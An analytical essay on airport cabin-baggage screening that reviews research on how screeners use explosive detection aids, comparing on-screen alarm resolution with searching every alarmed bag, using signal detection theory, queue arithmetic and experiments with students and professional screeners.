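Someone who wants both binding alarms and a human look at every bag thinks that either the machine or the screener should be able to send a bag to search, and that a bag should go through only if neither does. They don't have to think the machine is better or worse than the screener, so they can consistently act on its alarms without relying on it alone to clear bags.

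Another difference is that an airport can count its machines' false alarms in the ordinary course of work, but not their misses. A binding alarm leads to a search, which reveals whether the alarm was false. But a bag wrongly given a binding clearance goes to the aircraft, and no one learns of the mistake unless the bag was a test.

With the 80/5 machine, binding alarms alone would find 120 of the 150 simulated explosives. If screeners also looked at the other bags and found half of what the machine missed, the total would be 135.

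To make those 15 extra finds, screeners would have to inspect about 9,400 images that raised no alarm. At six seconds each, that would take nearly 16 hours, or about an hour per find. If one bag in a million held a real bomb, screeners would find one extra bomb in nearly 16,000 hours of inspection under the same assumptions. The inspection also catches guns and knives that the APIDS missed, so finding explosives doesn't have to justify all of that time.

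A supporter of alarm-only viewing can fairly object that letting anyone send a bag to search sets no limit on how many people should look at it. Two screeners looking independently at every image would find more than one would, but airports don't pay for that, so they already accept that at some point another look isn't worth it. The disagreement is about whether even one screener's look is worth it when the machine raises no alarm, and the fact that a missed bomb is worse than a needless search doesn't settle that.

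### The facts that would decide it

The case for having screeners look at every bag depends largely on how many of the explosives missed by the machine they would find. The figure of one half above is only an assumption, and the true share probably depends on the kind of explosive missed. If the misses are mostly IEDs with recognisable parts, screeners might find nine in ten of them, or 27 of the 30 in the example, and the case would be strong. If they are mostly bare explosives, screeners might find one in ten, or three, and the case would be rather weak.

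Airports that use APIDS as an aid are well placed to find out how often alarm-only viewing would miss a weapon. If a screener rejects a bag that raised no alarm and the search turns up a knife, alarm-only viewing would have missed it, unless a random alarm had selected the bag. Frankfurt could count such cases on more than 50 scanners. Fraport says that months of testing produced "valuable results" but doesn't say what they were. For explosives, airports would have to rely on covert tests and inserted images.

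It also matters whether screeners judge images better when they see fewer of them, and whether airports would let them spend longer on each one. A trial like the one CATSA is planning could measure both if it recorded what happens to threats that raise no alarm as well as how fast the queue moves.

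## Aids that give false alarms and aids that miss

Most bags are harmless, so screeners see far more of the machine's false alarms than its misses. Since about 2000, psychologists have studied whether people cope better with an aid that gives false alarms or one that misses things. Most of their participants were students, not screeners.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering a machine's alarm threshold exchanges misses for false alarms and leaves its sensitivity unchanged. The rates follow from d′ and the criterion c, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two bell curves:

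H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used two simulated aids with the same d′ of 1.93 and opposite criteria. Applied to the earlier example of 10,000 bags with 150 simulated explosives, their settings give these results:

| Threshold | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Explosives missed | False alarms | PPV |
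|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +0.44 | 70% | 8% | 45 | 788 | 12% |
| Low | −0.44 | 92% | 30% | 12 | 2,955 | 4% |

The low threshold finds 33 more explosives and causes 2,167 more false alarms, or about 66 for each additional explosive found. If one bag in a million held a real bomb, the low threshold would cause about a million more false alarms for each additional bomb found.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how bad each mistake is. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule for the best threshold:

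β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is again the share of bags with a threat, and a reading exactly at the threshold is β times as likely from a bag with a threat as from a harmless one. In the example, the high threshold is best under this rule if a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low threshold is best if a miss is about 150 times as bad. Huegli and colleagues noted in 2025 that designers usually prefer a low threshold, which is understandable when a miss could destroy an aircraft.

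But the rule is about the machine alone. If screeners uphold every correct alarm from the high-threshold machine, they find 105 explosives. The low-threshold machine gives 138 correct alarms, but if its many false alarms led screeners to dismiss more than about a quarter of the correct ones, they would find fewer explosives than with the high-threshold machine. This is a realistic worry because compliance among the 122 professional screeners tested by Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) depended on the machine's PPV.

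### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

The engineer Joachim Meyer proposed in the early 2000s that compliance and reliance are separate responses with separate causes. Someone who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms are correct (the PPV), while someone who hears nothing needs to know how often silence is correct (the negative predictive value, or NPV). A rational user would therefore comply less with an aid that gives many false alarms and rely less on one that often misses, but neither problem would affect the other response.

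Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, describe how each kind of error should affect the people using an aid. False alarms make people slow to respond to alarms, or lead them to ignore alarms altogether (the cry-wolf effect). Misses make people keep checking the raw information themselves, so they do worse at their other tasks.

Early tests only partly supported the theory. Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated unmanned aircraft while an aid monitored its gauges. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, although the evidence was statistically weak. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking and aids that were right 60% of the time. Frequent false alarms made people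 look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, an effect the theory predicts only for misses.

Dixon and colleagues then designed a stronger test with 32 undergraduates, eight in each of four groups. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its permitted range in 40 of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when they noticed such a failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth had an aid that never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

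Unaided students detected failures with a d′ of 3.03. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did reliably worse, at 2.04, while those with the miss-prone aid reached 2.61, which was not reliably different from unaided performance. False alarms also reduced reliance on the aid. Even before any alarm had sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge. They did not need to watch it, because their aid never missed a failure.

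This is good evidence that the two responses are not independent, but weaker evidence that false alarms do more harm overall, because the two imperfect aids did not differ reliably in their effect on steering. Screeners also have no steering task, and they usually have to inspect the image whether or not the machine alarms. Lower reliance would therefore probably show up as slower inspection or more rejected bags, and some of the extra attention might even be useful.

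Wiczorek and colleagues used a task closer to baggage screening. Sixty undergraduates looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits and answered "threat" or "no threat". Half of the grids contained a 3. Two seconds before each image, a red or green cue showed the aid's classification. Some blocks had no cues, so the researchers could measure each student's unaided criterion. They measured compliance as the shift from that criterion after a red cue, and reliance as the shift after a green cue.

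Raising the share of correct green cues from 75% to 95% did not affect compliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. The same change to the red cues, however, increased reliance. When the red cues were less accurate, students ignored the green cues altogether, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

The aid with the poorer red cues also had a lower d′ than the aid it was compared with (1.93 against 3.03), so the students may have stopped relying on it because it was worse overall, not because of its false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses so much that any sign of trouble makes them stop relying on an aid.

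### Experiments with baggage images

The first baggage experiments in this line of research were about age. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, asked 45 young and 45 elderly adults to search X-ray images of luggage. Some of them had an aid with a 90% hit rate and a 25% false-alarm rate, close to the 86% and 20% of CASRA's machine. Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues (2006), in *Age and automation interact to influence performance*, later found that the effect of automation depended on the user's age, so results from twenty-year-old students may not apply to a whole workforce. The 2003 experiment used only one setting of the aid, so it cannot show whether false alarms or misses do more harm.

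Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing*, compared aids that give false alarms with aids that miss, and found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Rice and McCarley thought this might be because false alarms are easier to notice.

Framing, the form in which an aid expresses its judgement, may also affect how much people rely on it. If an aid gives a signal for "threat" and nothing for "no threat", its false alarms appear on the screen but its misses don't. Explosive detection systems work this way. Wiczorek and colleagues removed this difference by showing students a cue on every trial and telling them afterwards whether they had been right. The students still came to rely less on the aid that was prone to false alarms, so visibility on the screen can't be the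 whole explanation for the drop in reliance.

The asymmetry does not always appear. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, looked for it in a simulated baggage task, with one aid prone to misses and another prone to false alarms. They also used points to encourage participants to be cautious, neutral or quick to report a target, to test whether people prefer an aid that shares their bias. Participants reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, whatever their own bias. Otherwise, neither speed nor accuracy generally differed between the two aids.

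How obvious an aid's error is may affect trust more than whether it is a false alarm or a miss. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites 2006 experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which participants searched for targets with the help of an aid. Participants distrusted the aid and underestimated its reliability when it failed on images they found easy. Misses and false alarms on these images damaged trust to a similar degree. Müller suspects that false alarms seemed more damaging than misses in other studies because the tasks were so hard that participants didn't notice many of the misses.

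If that is right, explosive detection systems are likely to lose screeners' trust. A red frame around a shoe is an obvious mistake, and screeners see such mistakes all day. When the machine misses a bare explosive, the screener will probably miss it too, and will learn of the error only if the explosive was part of a test. So even if both kinds of error damage trust equally when noticed, screeners at a checkpoint mostly notice the false alarms.

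### The best possible use of an aid

Claiming that people use an aid badly requires knowing how well they could use it. An ideal user keeps two criteria for reporting a threat, a lenient one for images with an alarm and a strict one for images without. The gap between them should depend only on how informative the aid is. It should be zero if the aid is useless and widen as the aid improves, until the user of a perfect aid follows it on every image.

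The joint hit rate is then H·a + (1 − H)·b, as before, where a is now the user's hit rate with the lenient criterion and b the hit rate with the strict one. The joint false-alarm rate has the same form, and the two rates together give a joint d′. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest joint d′ for many pairs of human and machine, and found that a simple formula comes close:

joint d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₘ² − 0.3·d′ₕ·d′ₘ)

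The subscripts stand for human and machine. Two partners who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the human 1, they can reach at most 2.06, which is hardly better than the machine alone. These figures assume that the user weighs the machine's advice perfectly. A user who trusts the better machine too little will do worse than the machine alone.

Even these modest gains are probably too high for baggage screening, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the human and the machine make errors independently, whereas a screener and an EDSCB work from the same X-ray measurement. On the other hand, a single d′ does not show the screeners' advantage with IEDs, so the formula predicts the smallest gains for bare explosives.

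Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to the ideal when deciding with an aid. They recruited 113 adults, with an average age of about 22, at an Australian university for three experiments. Participants judged whether images made of orange and blue dots contained more orange or more blue. They completed 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid's sensitivity (d′) was 3, well above that of most participants.

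The aid raised the average d′ by 0.54, but participants remained 0.69 below what ideal use of its yes-or-no advice would have given them. They were also 0.29 below the result of a much simpler policy, letting either the participant or the aid, whichever was better, make every decision. In two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this made no detectable difference.

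Their answers suggest that this happened because they adjusted their criterion too little. After advice from the aid, they moved it in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. People make the same error in many detection tasks, with or without an aid.

Bartlett and McCarley also calculated the effect of counting a target as reported whenever either the human or the aid reports it. Joint d′ would have been 0.46 higher than participants achieved using their own discretion. Automated decision works by the same rule, provided that screeners still inspect every image. The comparison comes from dot images and a calculation, but it shows that a rigid rule can beat discretion even when it adds false alarms.

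People did even worse with baggage. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, again with a 93% accurate aid. The experiments varied when the advice appeared, how sure participants could be of what the target looked like, and how common targets were. In all three, participants performed most like someone who settles each disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin.

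Under the coin-toss policy, the joint hit rate is the average of the machine's hit rate, H, and the screener's, h, or (H + h)/2. If the machine detects 80% of explosives and a screener working alone detects 50%, together they would detect 65%, which is worse than the machine alone. The joint false-alarm rate is also the average of the two individual rates.

Better machines cannot be expected to solve the problem either. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested 127 participants with tasks of different difficulty and aids of different quality. Participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not rely on the aid more when they had good reason to. A CT scanner marking a bare explosive seems to be such a case.

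### Subway screening in Beijing

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint with graduate students at Tsinghua University. The students had nine seconds to decide whether an image contained a gun, knife, pair of scissors or cutter, and 30% of the images did. The machine that advised them was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. When it gave a simple "Danger" or "Safe" message, the sensitivity (d′) of student and machine together was about 70% higher than that of the machine alone in the group with the 70% accurate machine, 41% higher in the 80% group and 11% higher in the 90% group.

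It would be easy to conclude that people add less as machines improve because they become lazy or too trusting. But the gain has to shrink. Zhou puts the students' unaided d′ at roughly 2, and with that value Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives the best result an ideal user could have reached:

| Machine accuracy | Machine alone (d′) | Student and machine (d′) | Ideal use (d′) | Actual gain | Ideal gain |
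|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 70% | 101% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 41% | 43% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 11% | 17% |

An ideal user's gain would have shrunk similarly, from about 101% to 17%. The result in the first row also looks much less impressive compared with the student instead of the machine. The joint d′ of 1.8 is below the 2 that Zhou attributes to students working alone, so the weakest machine may have made the students slightly worse.

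I would not put much weight on any single number here.

Each group had only six students, and each student saw only 30 images containing a prohibited item for each type of alarm, so chance alone could shift one student's hit rate by more than ten percentage points. The experiment did not test students without the aid, so it could not confirm the figure of 2. Zhou recruited 21 students, analysed 18 and explains only one of the three exclusions, saying that the student was less accurate than the machine. Excluding people for that reason inflates the apparent gain over the machine.

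Zhou also tried a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the machine was less certain. Students using it with the 90% machine reached a d′ of 1.87, below the machine's own 2.56 and reliably worse than with the simple alarm. A third version, which Zhou calls automated decision, was really alarm-only viewing, because it hid every image that the machine classified as safe. Students in the 70% group found it unacceptable, but those in the 90% group were willing to accept it. Zhou did not compare its detection performance with the other two versions.

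### When most alarms are false

In Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, the aid's advice was correct 93% of the time whichever answer it gave, so an ideal participant would nearly always have followed it. An alarm at a checkpoint is a much weaker reason to believe anything. The criterion an ideal user should adopt after an alarm is

β = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

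The 80/5 machine has a PPV of 20%, so the first term is 4. If a needless search were as bad as a missed explosive, an ideal screener would uphold an alarm only when the image itself raised the odds of a threat at least fourfold, and would be right to dismiss most alarms. A screener who can't tell anything from the image should uphold the alarm only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless search. For the 86/20 machine, the first term is about 15.

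Those conditions are easy to meet, but they count tests as real bombs. With one real bomb in a million bags, the figure for the 80/5 machine rises from 4 to about 62,000 searches, or a little over 5,000 hours of work at five minutes each. The finding that students make too little use of a 93% accurate aid does not show whether a missed bomb is worse than that much searching, which is a value judgement.

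## Letting screeners clear alarms compared with searching every alarmed bag

Professional screeners are trained to recognise bombs, so they might use an automated aid better than the students in most of those experiments. In 2018 Hättenschwiler and colleagues reported two experiments with screeners from two international airports. They compared screeners working without an EDSCB, screeners who resolved its alarms on screen, and automated decision, in which every alarmed bag is searched. Machine and screener together detected explosives best under automated decision. Their joint false-alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers thought it would be acceptable for an airport.

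### Who gained from the machine

Experienced screeners already detected IEDs well, so the machine improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year in the job, it substantially improved detection of both.

New screeners have more to gain from automated detection because they miss more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced screener finds 90% of IEDs unaided and a new screener finds 60%, and that the machine marks 80% of the IEDs each would miss. If both accept every correct alarm, the experienced screener gains 8 percentage points and the new screener gains 32. With bare explosives, screeners at any level of experience have room to improve.

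The screeners at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with automated aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference. But newcomers are a large enough group to matter. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 47 of the 98 screeners had less than a year's experience, though all 98 came from one airport.

It is less clear whether on-screen resolution helps with bare explosives at all. The 2018 paper's summary attributes better detection of them to the EDSCB but doesn't specify which procedure produced the gain. *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (Sterchi, 2019), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reports that detection of bare explosives rose only when screeners could not overrule the machine, and that on-screen resolution helped only inexperienced screeners, and only with IEDs. The two accounts are consistent if all the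 improvement with bare explosives came from automated decision.

Even a good machine makes no difference if the screener upholds its alarms only on objects that he or she would have rejected anyway. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), screeners in the 2018 study dismissed roughly half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. If a machine marks 86% of these explosives and the screener upholds half of those alarms, together they find 43% plus a few that the machine missed, so a screener who could find 45% alone would hardly benefit.

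The 2018 study used a single-view machine, and aviation authorities wanted to know whether its results would hold for the multi-view machines more common in airports. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested this with two-view images and three simulated machines, including the 86/20 machine. Screeners using that machine again ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. They did well with IEDs whichever machine they used, with a joint hit rate between 79% and 88%, even though one machine found only 21% of explosives. Letting screeners clear alarms therefore reduces detection mainly for bare explosives.

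### What automated decision adds

Part of the advantage of automated decision is simple arithmetic. If screeners treat bags without an alarm the same way under both procedures, the earlier formula for the joint hit rate gives

increase in joint hit rate = H·(1 − a)

increase in joint false-alarm rate = FA·(1 − a′)

Here a is the share of correct alarms that screeners would have upheld on screen, and a′ is the share of false alarms they would have upheld. If screeners treat bags without alarms the same way under both procedures, neither increase can be negative, so searching every alarmed bag must lead to at least as many explosives found and at least as many harmless bags searched. An experiment is needed to measure the two increases and test this assumption.

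If screeners clear nine in ten false alarms, then by the second formula, automated decision with a machine that has a 20% false-alarm rate sends an extra 18% of harmless bags to search. That is far more than the slight increase described in the 2018 study, so its machine must have raised far fewer false alarms, or its screeners must have cleared far fewer of them. The study's finding that the extra searches were acceptable therefore doesn't carry over to a machine with a 20% rate.

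The 2022 experiment supplies enough detail to estimate both increases for a different machine, which detected 75% of bombs and had a 9% false-alarm rate. The bombs in this experiment were hard for screeners to recognise. Screeners resolved every alarm on screen, so the figures for automated decision below are a calculation from their responses, averaged over the two groups that used the machine:

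| | Bombs sent to search | Harmless bags sent to search |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75% | 9% |
| On-screen resolution | 46% | 6% |
| Automated decision (calculated) | 82% | 14% |

If screeners had not been allowed to clear alarms, the share of bombs sent to search would have risen by 36 percentage points and the share of harmless bags by 8 points. On-screen resolution did much worse than relying on the machine alone, with no one viewing the images, and saved only about three searches per hundred harmless bags.

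The calculation assumes that screeners would inspect the other images just as carefully if they no longer decided whether to clear alarms. They might become less careful, or they might concentrate better on the remaining images. The 2018 experiments used an older machine, but they are valuable here because they included automated decision as a condition, and it still performed better than letting screeners clear alarms.

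The people who search the bags can also miss bombs, however, and under automated decision they have more than twice as many harmless bags to search. In the example, the advantage of automated decision would disappear if hurrying made them find only about 56% of the bombs they would otherwise have found. That seems unlikely with a few extra bags an hour, but the risk of hurried searches is a reason to care about queues for security as well as convenience.

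### How many searches a checkpoint can handle

*A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput* (Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2016) used a computer model to study how the extra searches affect throughput. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) explains the method, discrete event simulation. The computer steps through events, such as a bag arriving or a search ending, and each event changes the state of the checkpoint. This captures delays that a calculation based on averages would miss. For example, a single trace test may delay nobody, but if it takes staff away from searching bags by hand, a backlog can form.

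Sterchi and Schwaninger took the model's parameters from an experiment with screeners and an EDSCB and from an analysis of the work. They varied the group of screeners, the machine's false-alarm rate and the time needed to resolve an alarm with a trace test. There were three groups, 15 false-alarm rates plus a checkpoint without an EDSCB, and three durations. The computer simulated an hour of screening 200 times for each condition, or 38,400 hours in total. A single checkpoint open 18 hours a day would need about six years to collect as much. (The total implies 192 conditions, though the factors that CASRA lists give only 144.)

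In Sterchi's simulations, throughput fell as the machine's false-alarm rate rose. It improved when staff resolved alarms quickly and when screeners rejected few harmless bags. CASRA used these simulations to estimate that a checkpoint could search about 5% of bags without extra staff.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows why the limit can be so low. Suppose that a lane handles 300 bags an hour, that one person does all the searches, and that a search takes two minutes on average. If the arrivals and the search times are both random, the average wait before a search begins is

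W = t·ρ/(1 − ρ)

where t is the average search time and ρ is the share of the searcher's time that searches take up. With these invented figures:

| Bags searched | Search work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8% | 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10% | 60 minutes | Keeps growing |
| 20% | 120 minutes | Keeps growing, faster |

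Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% adds only nine searches an hour but quadruples the wait, to eight minutes. At 10%, the searcher has no spare time and never catches up after a busy spell. Cutting each search to one minute would reduce the wait at 8% to about 40 seconds, so the speed of a trace test can matter as much as the machine's false-alarm rate.

Screeners also send some bags to search that did not set off an alarm. If the machine alarms on 5% of harmless bags and screeners reject 3% of the rest, nearly 8% of harmless bags are searched. An airport that wants to search every alarmed bag can therefore free some search capacity by training screeners to reject fewer harmless bags.

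In the checkpoint model in *Effects of baggage volume and alarm rate on airport security* (2016), throughput and the time taken to get through the checkpoint were also highly sensitive to the alarm rate, while the amount of baggage had no effect on throughput. The 5% limit, however, comes from the Sterchi and Schwaninger simulation, and it would be different at a checkpoint with more search staff or slower trace tests.

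Models can also be wrong because staff don't always follow the official procedure. CASRA notes that screeners find easier and quicker ways of working, which a simulation based on the rulebook would miss. *Soziotechnische Optimierung von Luftsicherheitskontrollen III*, a master's thesis by Wyssenbach (2016), built a checkpoint simulation on empirical data. Wyssenbach, Sterchi and Schwaninger then modelled a Swiss checkpoint using documents, interviews with screeners and video from two occasions, and compared the model's predictions with what happened. They used the model to study risk-based and unpredictable screening. Running different alarm rates through the same model would be a good check on the 5% figure.

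The simulated machine in Huegli and colleagues' study had a false-alarm rate of 9%, and the updated multi-view machines that CASRA described in 2021 had rates below 10%. If the 5% figure is roughly right, an airport that has such machines and follows the policy Huegli and colleagues recommend would probably need more staff at the search table, faster tests, or some tolerance for queues.

### What CT changes

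CT may bring the alarm rate down to the level the simulation allows, but the figure usually given for CT, below 5%, began as a forecast. Huegli and colleagues attribute it to personal communication with airports and manufacturers in February 2020. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in the figure, and airports that have just bought the machines may not be much more impartial.

If the forecast has come true, searching every alarmed bag now requires far fewer extra searches. Where screeners would clear nine in ten false alarms, the policy adds searches for 18% of harmless bags at a false-alarm rate of 20%, 4.5% at a rate of 5%, and less than 2% at a rate of 2%. The gain in detection depends on how many correct alarms screeners would dismiss, so fewer false alarms reduce it only if they lead screeners to trust the machine more.

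Recent evidence from hold baggage supports CT but doesn't favor either way of resolving alarms. In *Detecting Bombs in Hold Baggage*, Latscha and Schwaninger (2026) found that screeners detected bombs better with three-dimensional images than with two-dimensional images of the same quality, especially in complex bags. The three-dimensional images could take longer to inspect, but the systems that produced them were still more efficient because they raised fewer false alarms.

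Retraining need not be a large part of the cost. In their hold-baggage study, Hättenschwiler and colleagues concluded that screeners who are used to multi-view images don't need extensive training to perform comparably well with three-dimensional images. ICAO, however, advises training with the new images and says staff will also need to learn any new rules for resolving alarms.

Cabin bags differ from hold bags, and their contents change with the rules. Smiths Detection's *Customising Compliance* describes CT as the only checkpoint technology to have gained C3 approval. Since passengers need to unpack less at the higher standards, the software examines fuller bags, and each additional item may trigger an alarm. A false-alarm rate that was low for one set of bags may rise when passengers leave different items inside.

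The public list of cabin explosive detection systems that ECAC updated on 6 July 2026 gives each machine's configuration, the standard it met and the dates of notification. A buyer can't work out from this how often a machine will stop passengers' bags at a particular airport. A useful measurement of that rate would have to specify the machine's configuration, including its software version. The Analogic ConneCT scanner, for instance, is listed more than once at C2 with different versions of the detection software, and a false-alarm rate measured with one version may not hold for the next.

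### Simulator tests and trials with passengers

CASRA's advice in 2021 and the recommendation by Huegli and colleagues in 2022 both draw on experiments with simulated machines, the computer model, and information from airports and manufacturers. Neither relies on a search rate measured with live passengers. The estimated gain in detection is better supported than the estimated effect on queues, because it comes from screeners' actual judgments of images rather than from a computer simulation.

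Huegli and colleagues tested their screeners in the airport's training facilities, in groups of up to six, with a limit of 15 seconds per image. Many of the images came from regular screening at a European airport, but the test was not a trial of the airport's procedures, because rejecting a bag created no work for a colleague and no delay for a passenger. A study with Oslo Airport, described in the July 2018 issue of CASRA's *Science & Security*, was similar in this respect. The airport was introducing remote screening, and the screeners worked through a simulated cabin-baggage task for an hour.

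Researchers can also follow screeners for longer and during their normal work. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* lists a four-month field study of baggage screeners, although that study examined time on task and workload rather than who should resolve alarms.

CASRA gives sensible reasons for starting with a simulation. Live trials are slow and expensive, and they can confuse passengers and stress staff. It presents simulation as a way to decide which changes are worth trying live. ICAO suggests a trial or pilot when an authority introduces new equipment, partly to test the new procedures.

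Government rules for checkpoints give airports little reason to measure the whole process. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on XP-DITE, a European project on checkpoint design, explains that the rules cover individual components, such as the types of equipment and the outline of each screening process. The project called for methods to evaluate the checkpoint as a system. For alarms, that would mean counting how many threats and how many harmless bags reach the search table, and recording what staff find there.

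In a trial of 10,000 bags, an airport could measure a search rate of about 5% to within half a percentage point. Measuring detection would take longer because it requires covert tests. If the two procedures differed as much as in the calculation from the 2022 experiment, 50 tests of each would probably be enough to show the difference. About 23 of the 50 test bags would reach the search table under on-screen resolution, and about 41 under automated decision. If CT had narrowed the gap to 70% under on-screen resolution and 80% under automated decision, the airport would need about 300 tests of each procedure for a good chance of detecting the difference.

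## Why screeners dismiss correct alarms

Searching every bag that triggers an alarm finds more explosives than letting screeners clear alarms on screen, because screeners dismiss some correct alarms. Repeated false alarms may cause this (the cry-wolf effect), a long-standing concern in aviation. In their work on checked baggage, the National Academies cited studies suggesting that frequent false alarms may make screeners less likely to identify a real threat, because they come to expect a harmless cause. Two experiments led by David Hügli (who also publishes as Huegli) have since measured how often professional screeners dismiss correct alarms. The results give some reason to doubt that false alarms are the whole cause.

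### Three machines and 122 screeners

In 2020 Hügli and colleagues compared three simulated machines, chosen after discussions with national authorities. The 86/20 machine resembled the multi-view scanners then in use. The 60/5 machine had a stricter alarm threshold, which would let an airport search every bag it marked. The 21/5 machine imitated a policy of switching explosive detection on for only a quarter of bags, selected by passenger and flight risk. Screeners resolved all alarms on screen. Hügli gives the results in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021):

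| Machine (hit rate / false-alarm rate) | d′ | PPV in the test | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% / 20% | 1.92 | .3 | 28% |
| 60% / 5% | 1.90 | .5 | 48% |
| 21% / 5% | 0.84 | .3 | 32% |

Screeners' compliance followed a machine's PPV rather than its d′. It differed between the 86/20 and 60/5 machines, which have almost the same d′ but different PPVs. The 21/5 machine has the same PPV as the 86/20 machine but a much lower d′, and screeners agreed with it slightly more often, even though it misses four explosives in five and the 86/20 machine misses only one in seven.

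This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a screener looking at a red frame has about the same reason to believe either machine. The 21/5 machine's misses make it a poor detector, but they don't affect whether the alarms it raises are correct.

The machine's d′ affected detection. Screeners found many more bare explosives with either of the two better machines than they did unaided. This result is more favourable to on-screen resolution than those of the 2018 experiments, which used a single-view machine. But screeners still dismissed about half of the 86/20 machine's correct alarms on bare explosives, so they found fewer than it had marked.

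### What a compliance of 30% can mean

A compliance of 28% with a PPV of .3 looks as if screeners had noticed how often the machine was right and agreed with it that often. But very different screeners would produce the same figure. Take 100 alarms, of which 30 are correct:

| Screener | Correct alarms upheld (of 30) | False alarms upheld (of 70) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alarm correctly | 30 | 0 | 30% |
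| Upholds three in ten at random | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Sees some of the difference | 21 | 9 | 30% |

Hügli's screeners upheld correct alarms more often than false ones. According to CASRA, even with the 86/20 machine, screeners and machine together had a false-alarm rate only slightly above that of screeners working unaided.

Part of the rise in compliance from about 30% to 48% could also occur without any change in the screener's behaviour. Suppose a screener upholds 70% of correct alarms and 13% of false ones whichever machine is in use, as in the last row. Compliance would be 30% at a PPV of .3 and 41% at a PPV of .5, because a larger share of the alarms would be correct and the screener upholds correct alarms more often than false ones. On these invented figures, this effect accounts for more than half of the rise.

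Better evidence of a cry-wolf effect would come from comparing how screeners respond when machines with different false-alarm rates mark the same explosives. If false alarms cause the dismissals, screeners should dismiss fewer correct alarms when the machine raises fewer false ones. CASRA's account is consistent with this, since dismissals were most noticeable with the 86/20 machine. But screeners using the 60/5 machine, which had a quarter of the false-alarm rate, also found fewer bare explosives than the 60% the machine detected, so they were still dismissing some correct alarms.

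### Electronics in a tray or in the bag

The 2022 experiment kept the machine the same and changed the difficulty of the images. Huegli and colleagues tested 100 screeners and excluded two who had received the same identification number, leaving 98. Each screener inspected 384 images, of which 16 contained bombs that were harder than usual to recognise and 32 contained guns or knives. The machine marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the other 368 images, giving a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%.

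Two groups of screeners used the machine. One saw electronics in separate trays, as at most airports, and the other saw them left in the bag. A third group saw electronics in trays but had no machine. The researchers told the first two groups the machine's hit and false-alarm rates. All screeners practiced on 56 images with feedback, then took the test without feedback.

Screeners dismissed 42% of correct alarms when electronics were in trays and 54% when electronics were in the bag. They cleared 87% of false alarms with electronics in trays and 92% with electronics in the bag, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

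In both groups, 12 of the 46 alarms were correct, a PPV of 26%. The tray group upheld about 25% of all alarms, almost exactly the PPV, but the bag group upheld only about 18%. The PPV cannot explain this difference because it was the same for both groups.

### What the overrides cost

The results for electronics left in the bag are enough to work out how much detection the screeners gave up. They upheld 46% of correct alarms and found 18% of the bombs that the machine had missed, so

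joint hit rate = .75 × .46 + .25 × .18 = .39

The average screener accepted five or six of the 12 correct alarms and found fewer than one of the other four bombs. The machine alone would have found 12. This matches the researchers' report that the hit rate of screener and machine together was about 35 percentage points below the machine's.

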